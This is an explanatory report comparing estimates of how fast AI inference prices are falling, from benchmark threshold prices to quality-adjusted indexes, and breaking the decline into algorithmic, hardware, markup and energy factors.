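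Epoch AI's older data show the same slowdown. In November 2021, it cost $60 per million tokens to match the score of GPT-3, an early commercial OpenAI model, on a test of general knowledge. By December 2023 it cost $0.20, a fall of about 17-fold a year. By October 2024 it cost $0.07, a fall of only 3.5-fold a year since then. The slowdown could also help explain the acceleration that Epoch AI thought it saw in 2025, because trends that began in 2024 were still in their first year, when prices fall fastest. It cannot be the whole explanation, because prices also fell faster after January 2024 for performance levels that models had already reached by then.

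The scores that models reached first were also the easiest, so the gap between 31-fold and 1.7-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' results could reflect either age or difficulty. We will have to wait for today's hard scores to age to see whether their prices also start to fall more slowly.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The price falls 350-fold in two years on the slowing path, but would fall only 22-fold at the later rate of 4.7-fold a year. For a premium alone to explain the difference, the first seller's markup would have to be 16 times the markup two years later, which seems too much for a market with several competing developers. Costs probably also fall faster at first, because a developer trying to set a record has little reason to economise, and others can then distil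 the result into a smaller model.

### AI and earlier technologies

Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity in the century up to 1973. These multiples are ratios of logarithmic rates of decline, as the battery figures show. TechSpot reports that battery costs fell 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is a log rate of ln 100 / 33, or 0.14 a year. AI's 13-fold annual fall is a log rate of 2.56, which is 18 times as large.

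The comparison is therefore between log rates, meaning that batteries took about 18 years to fall in price by the same factor as AI does in one year. The next table lists the other rates that the multiples imply.

| | Multiple | Log rate | Yearly fall | Time to fall 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | – | 2.56 | 92% | 1 year |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% | 4 years |
| Computing, to 2001 | 6 | 0.43 | 35% | 6 years |
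| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% | 18 years |
| Electricity, to 1973 | 54 | 0.05 | 5% | 54 years |

The early end dates for computing and electricity do not bias the comparison in AI's favour. Both prices fell more slowly afterwards, so later data would have widened the gap with AI.

The length of the records does favour AI. Its measured record covers three years, and Roodman and Bye rely on what they call "coarser evidence" for the two years before that. The other records cover decades and include slow periods as well as fast ones. The cost of sequencing a genome fell about 5.5-fold a year in its best four years, from October 2007 to October 2011. AI is 1.5 times as fast as sequencing was in that period, compared with four times as fast over sequencing's full record. It is about 3.5 times as fast as the fastest decade in William Nordhaus's computing series, compared with six times as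 fast as the full series. AI is not ahead of sequencing's single fastest year.

The type of price makes a larger difference. Battery prices are averages of what buyers paid, while the AI figure tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score on one test. Zhu's hedonic estimate for AI is closer to a market average. Its log rate was 0.73 in the August 2026 version of his paper, slightly above the long-run rate for DNA sequencing, and 0.51 in the revised version, between the rates for computing and DNA sequencing. AI's large lead over earlier technologies therefore applies only to the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, and its lead in the prices of AI services generally is small at best.

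### Test answers and finished work

Most paid work continues after the model gives its answer, which is where a benchmark ends. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, using the name Mira, argued that the price of finished work also includes failed attempts, the software around the model and the person who approves the result, and expected that price to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

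Checking a model's work can also cost more than the model itself. Suppose a model drafts a report for $2, and an employee who earns $40 an hour spends half an hour checking it, for a total of $22. If the model's price falls 13-fold, the draft costs 15 cents, but the total falls only 8%, to $20.15. A more reliable model that cut the checking to 15 minutes would save $10, five times the original price of the draft.

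## Price indexes for AI services

Statisticians need a price index to work out how much more AI people are using. Suppose businesses spend $1 billion on AI services one year and $3 billion the next. They bought six times as much if the price of a given quality of service halved, and 39 times as much if it fell to a thirteenth. A threshold price, which tracks the cheapest model that passes a particular exam, is a poor guide here because much of the money goes to other models. Indexes that average over the market mostly show prices falling by 40% to 60% a year.

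### One quality scale from 64 benchmarks

The most detailed of these indexes is Zhu's. He collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 sellers, mostly from archived web pages. To measure quality, he used 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. No benchmark covers every model, so he estimated a single capability figure for each model from whatever scores it had:

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *a*(*θ* − *d*) + ε

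Here *s* is the model's score as a share of full marks, *θ* is its capability, *d* is the difficulty of the benchmark and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu sets *a* to 1 and *d* to 0 for GPQA Diamond. A model with a capability of 0 should therefore score 50% on that exam, one with a capability of 1 should score 73%, and one with a capability of 2 should score 88%.

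Two models tested on different benchmarks can still get comparable figures if other models were tested on both. Ten benchmarks, which Zhu calls anchors, have enough scores from both older and newer models to link the generations. He fits the anchors first and holds them fixed, so any defect in an anchor affects the whole scale.

For the roughly 500 models with both prices and capability estimates, Zhu regressed the logarithm of price on capability, with a separate term for each month, much as economists have done for chips and cloud services. He fitted the regression over overlapping 13-month windows and took only the latest monthly change from each, because the market value of capability was changing. Using his best estimates of capability, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times as much in the last.

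### A fall that came in steps

From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of existing models fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logs). Zhu's quality-adjusted index fell by 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89 in logs).

The average posted price per token rose by 0.07 a year in logs, while the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. At market prices for capability, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 gives the quality-adjusted fall of 0.51 a year.

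Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models entered the data. These included DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. In each month, models already on sale moved the index by no more than about 0.2%. A matched-model index therefore missed 86% of the decline.

The index fell by 0.81 in logs, or 56%, between January and December 2025. From January to July 2026 it rose by 0.05 in logs, or about 5%, but the interval runs from a fall of 17% to a rise of 32%.

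With so few steps, the yearly rate depends heavily on the start and end dates. Starting one month later leaves out the first step and lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Ending one month later raises it to 0.73, because the index dropped by about a third in August 2026. Zhu excludes that month because he took its prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. He discloses that he decided this after seeing the August figure. For the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero, so the drop mainly reflects a different selection of models. The live pages also listed hundreds of models that the archived pages did not, so part of the drop could be a real fall missing from the earlier data.

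The estimated rate of decline also depends on how errors in the capability estimates are treated. The main index draws 20 random values for each model from the range its scores allow, then combines the results. Random errors in capability weaken its measured relation to price, so the regression undervalues improvement and understates the fall. Using the single best estimate for each model gives a decline of 0.89 a year, but treats uncertain figures as exact. A standard correction for such errors gives 0.75. Zhu does not know which treatment is right for these data.

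### Six suspect benchmarks

Zhu had planned to test whether models had trained on the test questions by comparing models released before and after each anchor benchmark came out. Seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so he instead checked whether models from different years, with the same overall capability, did unusually well or badly on a particular anchor.

Six of the nine anchors he could test this way showed such differences, including GPQA Diamond, the exam behind many of the best-known threshold prices. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove that the questions leaked, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

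Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The models ranked almost the same as before, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but prices fell more slowly on the new scale. The table gives the yearly fall in log price under each treatment of error, with 95% intervals. A negative figure would mean that prices rose.

| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
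| Random draws (main index) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Standard correction | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.71) |
| Best estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The difference between the two columns is within the margin of error for the main index but too large to be due to chance for the other two treatments.

Different scores can give a different price change even when the models' ranking stays the same. For example, say Models A and B are on sale in year 1, and Model C replaces them in year 2. Model A was trained on one test's questions, so leaving out that test lowers its score.

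| | Year | Price | Score, all tests | Score, without suspect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | $5 | 50 | 40 |
| Model B | 1 | $10 | 60 | 60 |
| Model C | 2 | $10 | 70 | 70 |

Both sets of scores rank C above B and B above A, but they imply different falls in the quality-adjusted price. With all the tests included, an extra 10 points doubled the price in year 1. A model as good as C would therefore have cost $20 that year, and since C sells for $10, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 50%. Without the suspect test, it takes 20 points to double the price, so 10 points add only 41%. A model as good as C would then have cost about $14, and the price has fallen by 29%.

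Much the same happened in Zhu's data. Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the measured improvement in models over the period, but it greatly reduced the price difference associated with a given difference in capability. On his best estimates, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much with all ten anchor benchmarks and 1.6 times as much with the remaining four. A benchmark can therefore be good enough for choosing between models but unsuitable for a price index.

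The problem is worse for an index that divides price by a capability score. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) built such an index in *Is Software Eating the World?*, using the launch prices of frontier models from March 2023 to March 2026 and a score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They estimate that the price per token fell by 24.5% a year and the price per unit of capability by 38.5% (interval 14% to 56%).

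The second figure is close to Zhu's 40%, but the agreement means little because the zero point of Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so GPT-5 counts as 15% more capable. With scores of 30 and 50, it would count as 67% more capable, and the same prices would show a faster fall. Zhu's regression avoids this problem, because adding 100 points to every model's score would not change his result. Bontadini and colleagues also leave DeepSeek-R1 out of their trend as a one-off shock from a new competitor, while Zhu attributes about a third of his February 2025 step to it.

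### The price of a completed task

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. One version of this index rises by about 36% a year, another rises by about 120% and a third falls by about 38%. The interval for the first runs from a fall of 46% a year to a fourfold rise, and the intervals for the other two also include both falls and rises. The data therefore do not establish whether completed tasks became cheaper.

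The main weakness is the token counts. Artificial Analysis measured them in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each model's count to all earlier months. Two-thirds of his observations therefore combine an older price with a later token count. If a developer had updated a model in 2025 to write shorter answers, the index would not have reflected the saving.

The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some level of performance in Epoch AI's study. Zhu concludes that he cannot test the 13-fold estimate with his index, and he withdrew a per-task result from an earlier version.

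### The OECD's index

The OECD has its own quality-adjusted price index, which covers text, image and audio models. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) report in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* that it fell by about 80% in two years. Zhu gives the exact period as March 2023 to January 2025, which makes the fall about 58% a year.

A later policy brief, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), reports that prices for text models alone fell by nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026. That is about 50% a year. The lower rate may not mean that the decline slowed, because the two figures cover different kinds of model and their periods overlap by a year.

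The OECD makes some allowance for reasoning models. According to the OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on its methods, the index gives input tokens a weight of 75% and adjusts the output price for hidden reasoning tokens. Suppose a model charges $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and writes four hidden tokens for every visible one. The customer pays for five output tokens to get one, so the adjusted price should be 0.75 × $2 + 0.25 × $8 × 5, or $11.50, instead of $3.50. (The note appears to define the adjustment the other way up, as visible tokens divided by all output tokens. That would make the model look cheaper than one that does no reasoning, so it is probably a slip in the wording.)

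This adjustment accounts for reasoning within an answer but not for the number of steps in a task. The OECD warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task than ordinary chatbots. The cost of using AI may therefore rise even while the index falls.

### What buyers choose

Zhu and the OECD use posted prices and have little information on which models people buy. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) fills part of that gap with data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and programmers, so they may not represent buyers in general.

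On OpenRouter, the average price that buyers paid per token showed no clear trend in 2025. Input tokens cost about $1 per million, and output tokens cost between $2 and $4. Over the same year, the median score of the models people used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on Artificial Analysis's index. Buyers mostly used lower quality-adjusted prices to get better models rather than to pay less per token.

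The lowest price for a model about as good as the original GPT-4 fell roughly 1,000-fold in two years, or about 32-fold a year. Few buyers saved that much. At almost any score, the most expensive models cost up to 100 times as much as the cheapest, and people kept buying some of the expensive ones. Open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same score and similar features, but they supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025.

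Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations. The benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, in which case the cheap model is partly a different product and threshold prices overstate the fall. Or buyers may care about privacy, reputation and customer support, and then the saving is available but many choose not to take it.

Sellers of closed models rarely change their prices. Weighted by use, closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. New versions often start at the old version's price, as when Anthropic replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet. Most customers of a new Sonnet model switched from older Sonnet models, so they got a better model for the same price.

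Few buyers stay with one model for long. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been on sale in February. But most firms concentrate their use on one model at a time, and even among those that use several, most send more than 90% of their work to a single model. Such firms are quite different from the buyer assumed in a threshold price, who moves each task to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears.

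### Reconciling 40% a year with 13-fold

The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. The table restates them as yearly falls.

| Measure | Period | Yearly fall | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price paid per token (Demirer and colleagues) | 2025 | About zero | What do buyers pay per token, whichever models they choose? |
| Prices of existing models (Zhu) | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 7% | What does a customer save by keeping the same model? |
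| Quality-adjusted list prices (Zhu) | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 40% | How fast do tokens of a given quality get cheaper across the market? |
| Quality-adjusted list prices, text models (OECD) | Jan 2024–Apr 2026 | About 50% | The same |
| Lowest token price at GPT-4's level (Demirer and colleagues) | Two years from 2023 | 97% (32-fold) | What is the least a buyer can pay per token for a fixed ability? |
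| Lowest cost per question at a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | 2023–2026 | 92% (13-fold) | What is the least a buyer can pay for a test answer of fixed quality? |

The difference between an average price and the lowest price explains only part of the gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. At the median capability level of January 2025, the lowest token price fell by 0.46 a year in logs, or 37%. At a level that only the top quarter of models had reached by then, it fell by 0.84 a year in logs, or 57%, which is still only a 2.3-fold yearly fall.

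Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of threshold. Seven models already met Zhu's higher standard in January 2025, so the price of meeting it had probably already gone through its fastest decline. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold average also includes that early phase, when prices fall much faster.

A price index also depends on whether it measures the price of a token or of an answer. Suppose an old model and a new one both charge $4 per million tokens, but the old model needs 20,000 tokens to answer a question and the new one needs 2,000. The cost of the answer falls from 8 cents to 0.8 cents, while the price per token stays the same. Roodman and Bye count that saving, along with savings from using a lower reasoning setting, but Zhu's main index does not. The cost of an answer can also rise while the price per token stays the same, because many newer models use more tokens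 than the ones they replace.

Some of the gap arises because the estimates cover different periods. Demirer and colleagues find that posted prices fell sharply between mid-2023 and early 2024 and then stayed fairly level. But timing cannot explain all of the gap, because the 725-fold fall in the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond ran from January 2025 to mid-2026, almost exactly the period Zhu's index covers.

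A market average that gave more weight to popular models would not necessarily show a slow fall. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu finds that the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year when models are weighted equally and about 21-fold when they are weighted by use. These figures come from a small group of models, a single year and a simpler regression, and their intervals are wide, but they still give reason to doubt that the average buyer saw a fall close to 40% a year.

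The studies also disagree about 2026. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July, while Roodman and Bye report that the cost of solving FrontierMath problems fell steeply in the middle of the year. Both could be right if the drop came late or affected only the hardest tasks. It is also unclear from these studies whether ordinary completed work is getting cheaper. Finding out would require measuring every month how many tokens each model uses on the same tasks, as Zhu recommends.

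## What makes AI cheaper, and how far each cause can go

The price of a task done by AI is the product of four factors:

price of a task = tokens per task × computation per token × cost of computation × markup

Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens on a model that performs 100 billion arithmetic operations per token, for a total of 10¹⁵ operations. If 10¹⁸ operations cost the seller $2, the task costs 0.2 cents to serve, and a seller who doubles that cost to set the price charges 0.4 cents. Halving the number of tokens, the operations per token, the cost per operation or the ratio of price to cost halves the price, and halving all four cuts it to one-sixteenth.

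### How much each cause has contributed

Outsiders cannot observe all four factors, so Gundlach and colleagues inferred their contributions from prices. They started with open-weight models because markups on these should be small, so a fall in price should reflect a fall in cost. Among the best-value open-weight models, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on competition mathematics. They divided these rates by 1.43, assuming that hardware gets 30% cheaper each year. The result, a little over 3-fold a year on both tests, is their estimate of progress in algorithms.

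They compared closed models with open ones to estimate the effect of markups. The table similarly compares their rates for open-weight models with their rates for all models together.

| Yearly fall in price due to | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Lower markups | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All causes | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

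In logarithms, algorithms account for 70% of the fall on the science exam and 48% in mathematics, where lower markups account for another 37%.

The 3-fold figure is uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond, and it applies only to models that were good value at release. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone. The 3-fold figure also counts any other causes of lower prices as "algorithms", such as hosts keeping their machines busier or accepting thinner margins.

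The hardware correction matters less. It relies on Epoch AI's "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which implies that costs fall by 23% a year, not 30%. Dividing by 1.3 instead of 1.43 would raise the algorithmic rate on GPQA Diamond to 3.5-fold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues also cite an experimental study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. If that gain took two years, it averages only about 1.8-fold a year, so it supports their estimate less than it seems to.

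### Fewer tokens for the same task

Models often set new records by writing more intermediate steps. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the record-holding model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement in best-value models' scores came with higher spending per question.

Once a model has reached a given score on a test, developers can look for ways to reach it with less reasoning. They can reward a model during training for correct answers that use fewer tokens, or let it vary the length of its reasoning with each question. On a competition mathematics test, a model that cost 10 cents to run scored about as well as one that had cost $1 three months earlier. That tenfold saving reflects both cheaper tokens and fewer of them, and it is hard to tell how much came from shorter reasoning because few token counts exist for older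 models.

How much shorter reasoning can save depends on what the buyer needs. If a model writes 9,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, removing all the reasoning would make the output 20 times cheaper, and any further cut would have to shorten the answer. An AI agent that reads 50,000 tokens of code before changing ten lines would save much less.

Sellers can, however, avoid processing the same text twice. In November 2026 two companies, WEKA and Nebius, tested a server on real coding sessions and found that 60% of its reading work went to text it had already processed. When they stored the earlier results in a larger shared memory, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). WEKA sells storage systems, so it stood to gain from this result.

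### Less computation for each token

For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter it uses, so the most direct way to reduce computation is to use fewer parameters.

Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The larger model can supply its estimated probability for every possible next token, which gives the small model more information than the correct answer alone. A 20-billion-parameter model that can replace a 200-billion-parameter one needs a tenth of the computation. But someone has to train the larger model first. If the most capable models stopped improving, developers would eventually run out of new abilities to copy.

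A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary, or dense, model of the same size. The saving at equal capability is smaller, because a dense model of that size would probably be more capable.

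In Gundlach and colleagues' data, mixture-of-experts models offer the best value among open-weight models at middle and high scores, while dense models offer the best value at the lowest costs. The researchers suggest that an expert is useful only above some critical size, so splitting a small model into experts does not help. Routing also adds overhead. However, the mixture-of-experts models in the data tend to be newer, so other improvements may explain some of their advantage.

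Lower-precision arithmetic stores each parameter in fewer binary digits. Developers used to run models with 16 digits per parameter, and many now use eight or four. Halving the number of digits lets a chip fetch twice as many parameters per second, and often perform twice as many operations, at some risk to accuracy. Going from 16 digits to four can cut costs by up to a factor of four, and going from four to one would cut them by at most the same factor again, leaving little to gain after that.

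Speculative decoding changes how a model writes. Normally a large model produces one token at a time and fetches its parameters from memory again for each one. With speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. The large model accepts the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. If the small model guesses four tokens and each has a 70% chance of acceptance, the average number of tokens per pass is

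1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ = 2.8

Epoch AI finds that the technique can double the speed of large models without raising costs or lowering performance. Whether it saves money is less certain, because a chip already doing as much arithmetic as it can loses time checking wrong guesses.

### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the 3-fold estimate with three others, all of which measure the computation needed to train a model rather than run it.

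| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Running language models, from open-weight prices, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold |
| Training language models, only gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold |

Tadepalli's combined estimate is 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Only the first row measures what matters for the price of inference, and it covers just 20 months.

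The last row comes from a separate study led by Gundlach, in which researchers retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency, but all but about 2.6-fold of that came from changes that help more as developers use more computation. If the same is true of inference, a halt in the growth of training runs could also slow the algorithmic gains that forecasters expect to continue regardless.

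### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI estimates the total computing speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides it by what buyers paid. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, computing speed per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. The cost of a given amount of computing therefore fell by about 33% a year, roughly twice as fast as Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs between 2015 and 2022.

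Nearly all of the improvement came in the second half of the period. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its next generation of chips, Blackwell. A trend measured within a single generation would have been badly misleading. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. That 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over nine years also works out at 49% a year, although this comparison covers only two chips.

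Epoch AI measures a chip's speed by multiplying the peak speed on its specification sheet by the number of bits in each operation. By this measure, a chip that doubles its peak speed by halving the bits is no faster, so savings from lower precision belong under computation per token. The figures stop before most of the memory shortage, which has since made AI hardware more expensive.

Nvidia's profit is part of the cost of computing for everyone who buys its chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This overstates the TPU's advantage for outside buyers, because Epoch AI counts what Google pays to have its chips made, without the margin an outside buyer would pay. Still, the gap suggests that stronger competition between chip designers could bring a substantial one-time drop in the cost of computing.

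Continued gains will also have to come from sources other than cheaper transistors, because the cost of a transistor is nearly flat on the newest manufacturing processes. Designers can build more specialised circuits and move memory closer to the processor, but it is unclear how long such improvements can sustain gains of 49% a year.

### Memory, links and busy machines

Chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the numbers they need. A dense model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each might run on a chip that can fetch 8 trillion bytes and perform 5,000 trillion operations per second. To generate one token for one user, the chip would take 12.5 milliseconds to fetch the parameters and 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic.

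A single fetch can supply a token for each of many users, so operators serve many users at once. Nexithon Technologies describes benchmark results in which Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, produced 804 tokens a second when handling five requests at a time and 48,929 when handling 1,536. If the system costs the same to run either way, each token costs about one sixty-first as much in the second case. But each user receives 32 tokens a second instead of 161, and one in ten waits more than nine seconds for the first token. Some AI services may therefore be cheap partly because they are slow.

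The chip must also hold a record of each user's conversation in memory. Long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps, can fill the memory before the chip nears full speed. Linked chips can share the load if data passes between them quickly.

For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, Epoch AI, 2026) proposes an Inference Performance Index that measures memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 does about 25 times as much agentic work as an H100 on this index, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Connecting the chips in groups of 72 instead of eight accounts for a 1.9-fold gain. Even at twice the price of an H100, a GB300 would do about 12 times as much agentic work per dollar, compared with 2.3 times as much on Epoch AI's arithmetic measure.

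In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applies the index to chip sales. The world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agentic work as before. These figures come from a model of particular workloads, and short chats would probably gain less.

Software can make as much difference as hardware. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing VC, collects measurements on chips with the same arithmetic speed. More memory bandwidth made one system 1.9 times as fast, and better software made another 19 times as fast. A gain that large suggests that the original software used the chip poorly, and an operator can fix that only once.

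These results also mean that some of the 3-fold progress Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms may come from better memory, faster links or fuller use of machines, because they corrected only for the price of arithmetic.

### What electricity contributes

Epoch AI models the yearly cost of a data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by a large American cloud company and filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. It stresses that real costs vary with location, design, financing and power source.

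A data center that draws 1 gigawatt on average uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* assumes a price of $50 to $80 per megawatt-hour, and at the midpoint the electricity would cost about $570 million a year. Figures from the research firm Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, imply that such a site costs about $35 billion to build, close to a third of it for electrical and mechanical systems. Spreading the cost of computing equipment over five years and the rest over 15 gives $5.4 billion a year. Interest at 8% adds $1.4 billion a year, assuming that on average half the original investment is outstanding.

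Electricity is then about 8% of the $7.4 billion total, so doubling its price would raise the cost of computing by about 8%. If chips kept getting cheaper at 33% a year, they would offset that increase in a little over three months. A comparison between countries also suggests that chips matter more than electricity. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that American data centres are more cost-efficient than Chinese ones because they have access to better chips, even though electricity is cheaper in China.

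Electricity's share of the cost would grow if chip prices fell faster than chips' energy efficiency improved. If chips and buildings cost a hundredth of what they do now and energy use stayed the same, the total cost would fall only about 11-fold, and electricity would make up nearly 90% of what remained.

### Energy per query

Google estimated that a median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, including energy for idle machines and cooling. The AI chips used 58% of that energy. Google attributed most of the 33-fold fall in this figure over the previous year to changes in its models, and a smaller part to keeping its machines busier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar figure in June 2025, about 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query.

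More recently, Epoch AI estimated the energy for a 100-word message to a free chatbot at around 0.6 watt-hours. This estimate includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it doesn't mean that energy use has risen.

Longer tasks use more energy. If energy use rises in proportion to the number of tokens, a task that generates 40 times as many tokens as a typical Gemini answer uses about 10 watt-hours. Google's 33-fold fall is a poor guide to the general trend because it covers only one company in one year. The experimental study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found only a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 on the same hardware.

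### How much markup is left to cut

Competition can lower the price of AI without any technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden drop in the price of closed models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, but no matching drop among open-weight models. An earlier post by the same group, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, describes a similar break around May 2024 and suggests that cheap open-weight models had forced other developers to charge less for their next models.

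The price gap between open and closed models gives a rough upper limit on how much further competition can cut prices. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score and similar features. If the whole difference were markup, competition could make closed models 7.7 times cheaper. A price that falls 13-fold a year drops by that much in less than ten months. The true markup is probably smaller, since benchmarks can miss real differences between models.

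Prices can also fall below the full cost of a service because investors cover the losses or because sellers have too much capacity. In a glut like the one in fibre networks, AI companies could keep machines running as long as customers paid for electricity, staff and repairs. Electricity is only about 8% of the full cost in the calculation above, so prices could fall a long way before it made sense to switch the machines off. Prices that low would not last, because no one would buy new chips to provide services at those prices.

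### If only hardware kept improving

The table shows how the price of a task that costs $1 today would change if algorithms stopped improving and sellers had no markup left to cut. It starts from the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found for GPQA Diamond. The last two rows use Epoch AI's older and newer estimates of hardware progress, 30% and 49% more performance per dollar each year.

| What continues | Yearly fall | Price after three years | Time to become ten times cheaper |
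|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, hardware and markup cuts | 81% | 0.7 cents | 1.4 years |
| Algorithms and hardware | 78% | 1 cent | 1.5 years |
| Hardware only, newer estimate | 33% | 30 cents | 5.8 years |
| Hardware only, older estimate | 23% | 46 cents | 8.8 years |

If markups stopped falling, it would make little difference here, though it would matter more in mathematics. If algorithms stopped improving, the task would cost 30 to 46 times as much after three years as it would if algorithms and hardware both kept improving.

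A complete stop in algorithmic progress is an extreme case. If the log rate of progress halved instead, algorithms would still divide the price by about 1.8 each year. Combined with hardware improving at the newer rate, this would make the price fall by 63% a year.

The hardware rate could also be higher than the one used in these rows. If the amount of agentic work per unit of arithmetic kept growing 1.8-fold a year, hardware alone would make that work about 62% cheaper each year. That growth seems unlikely to last, because part of the recent gain came from connecting many more chips, and each larger group of chips is harder to build than the last.

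### Which limits are near

Chip supply is the most immediate constraint. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, and that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. He expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones that keep improving.

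If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and better algorithms triple the work each unit can do, sellers can supply about eight times as much work of a given quality each year. If buyers want more than that at current prices, sellers can raise their markups even as their costs fall. This limit on price declines is near but probably temporary, because more factories and data centres would eventually relieve the shortage, as new factories did for polysilicon.

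A more lasting limit is how small a model can be and still do a useful job. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1 billion parameters can hold about 250 megabytes of facts, however well its developer trains it. A small model can retrieve facts it hasn't stored, but it then has to process more tokens.

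Simple tasks may already be close to this limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 1.7-fold a year for the lowest GPQA Diamond scores. After their hardware correction, only about 1.2-fold a year is left for algorithms and markups. That is hard to reconcile with the 4.7-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye found for two-year-old levels of performance, unless the lowest scores on this exam are unusually close to their floor.

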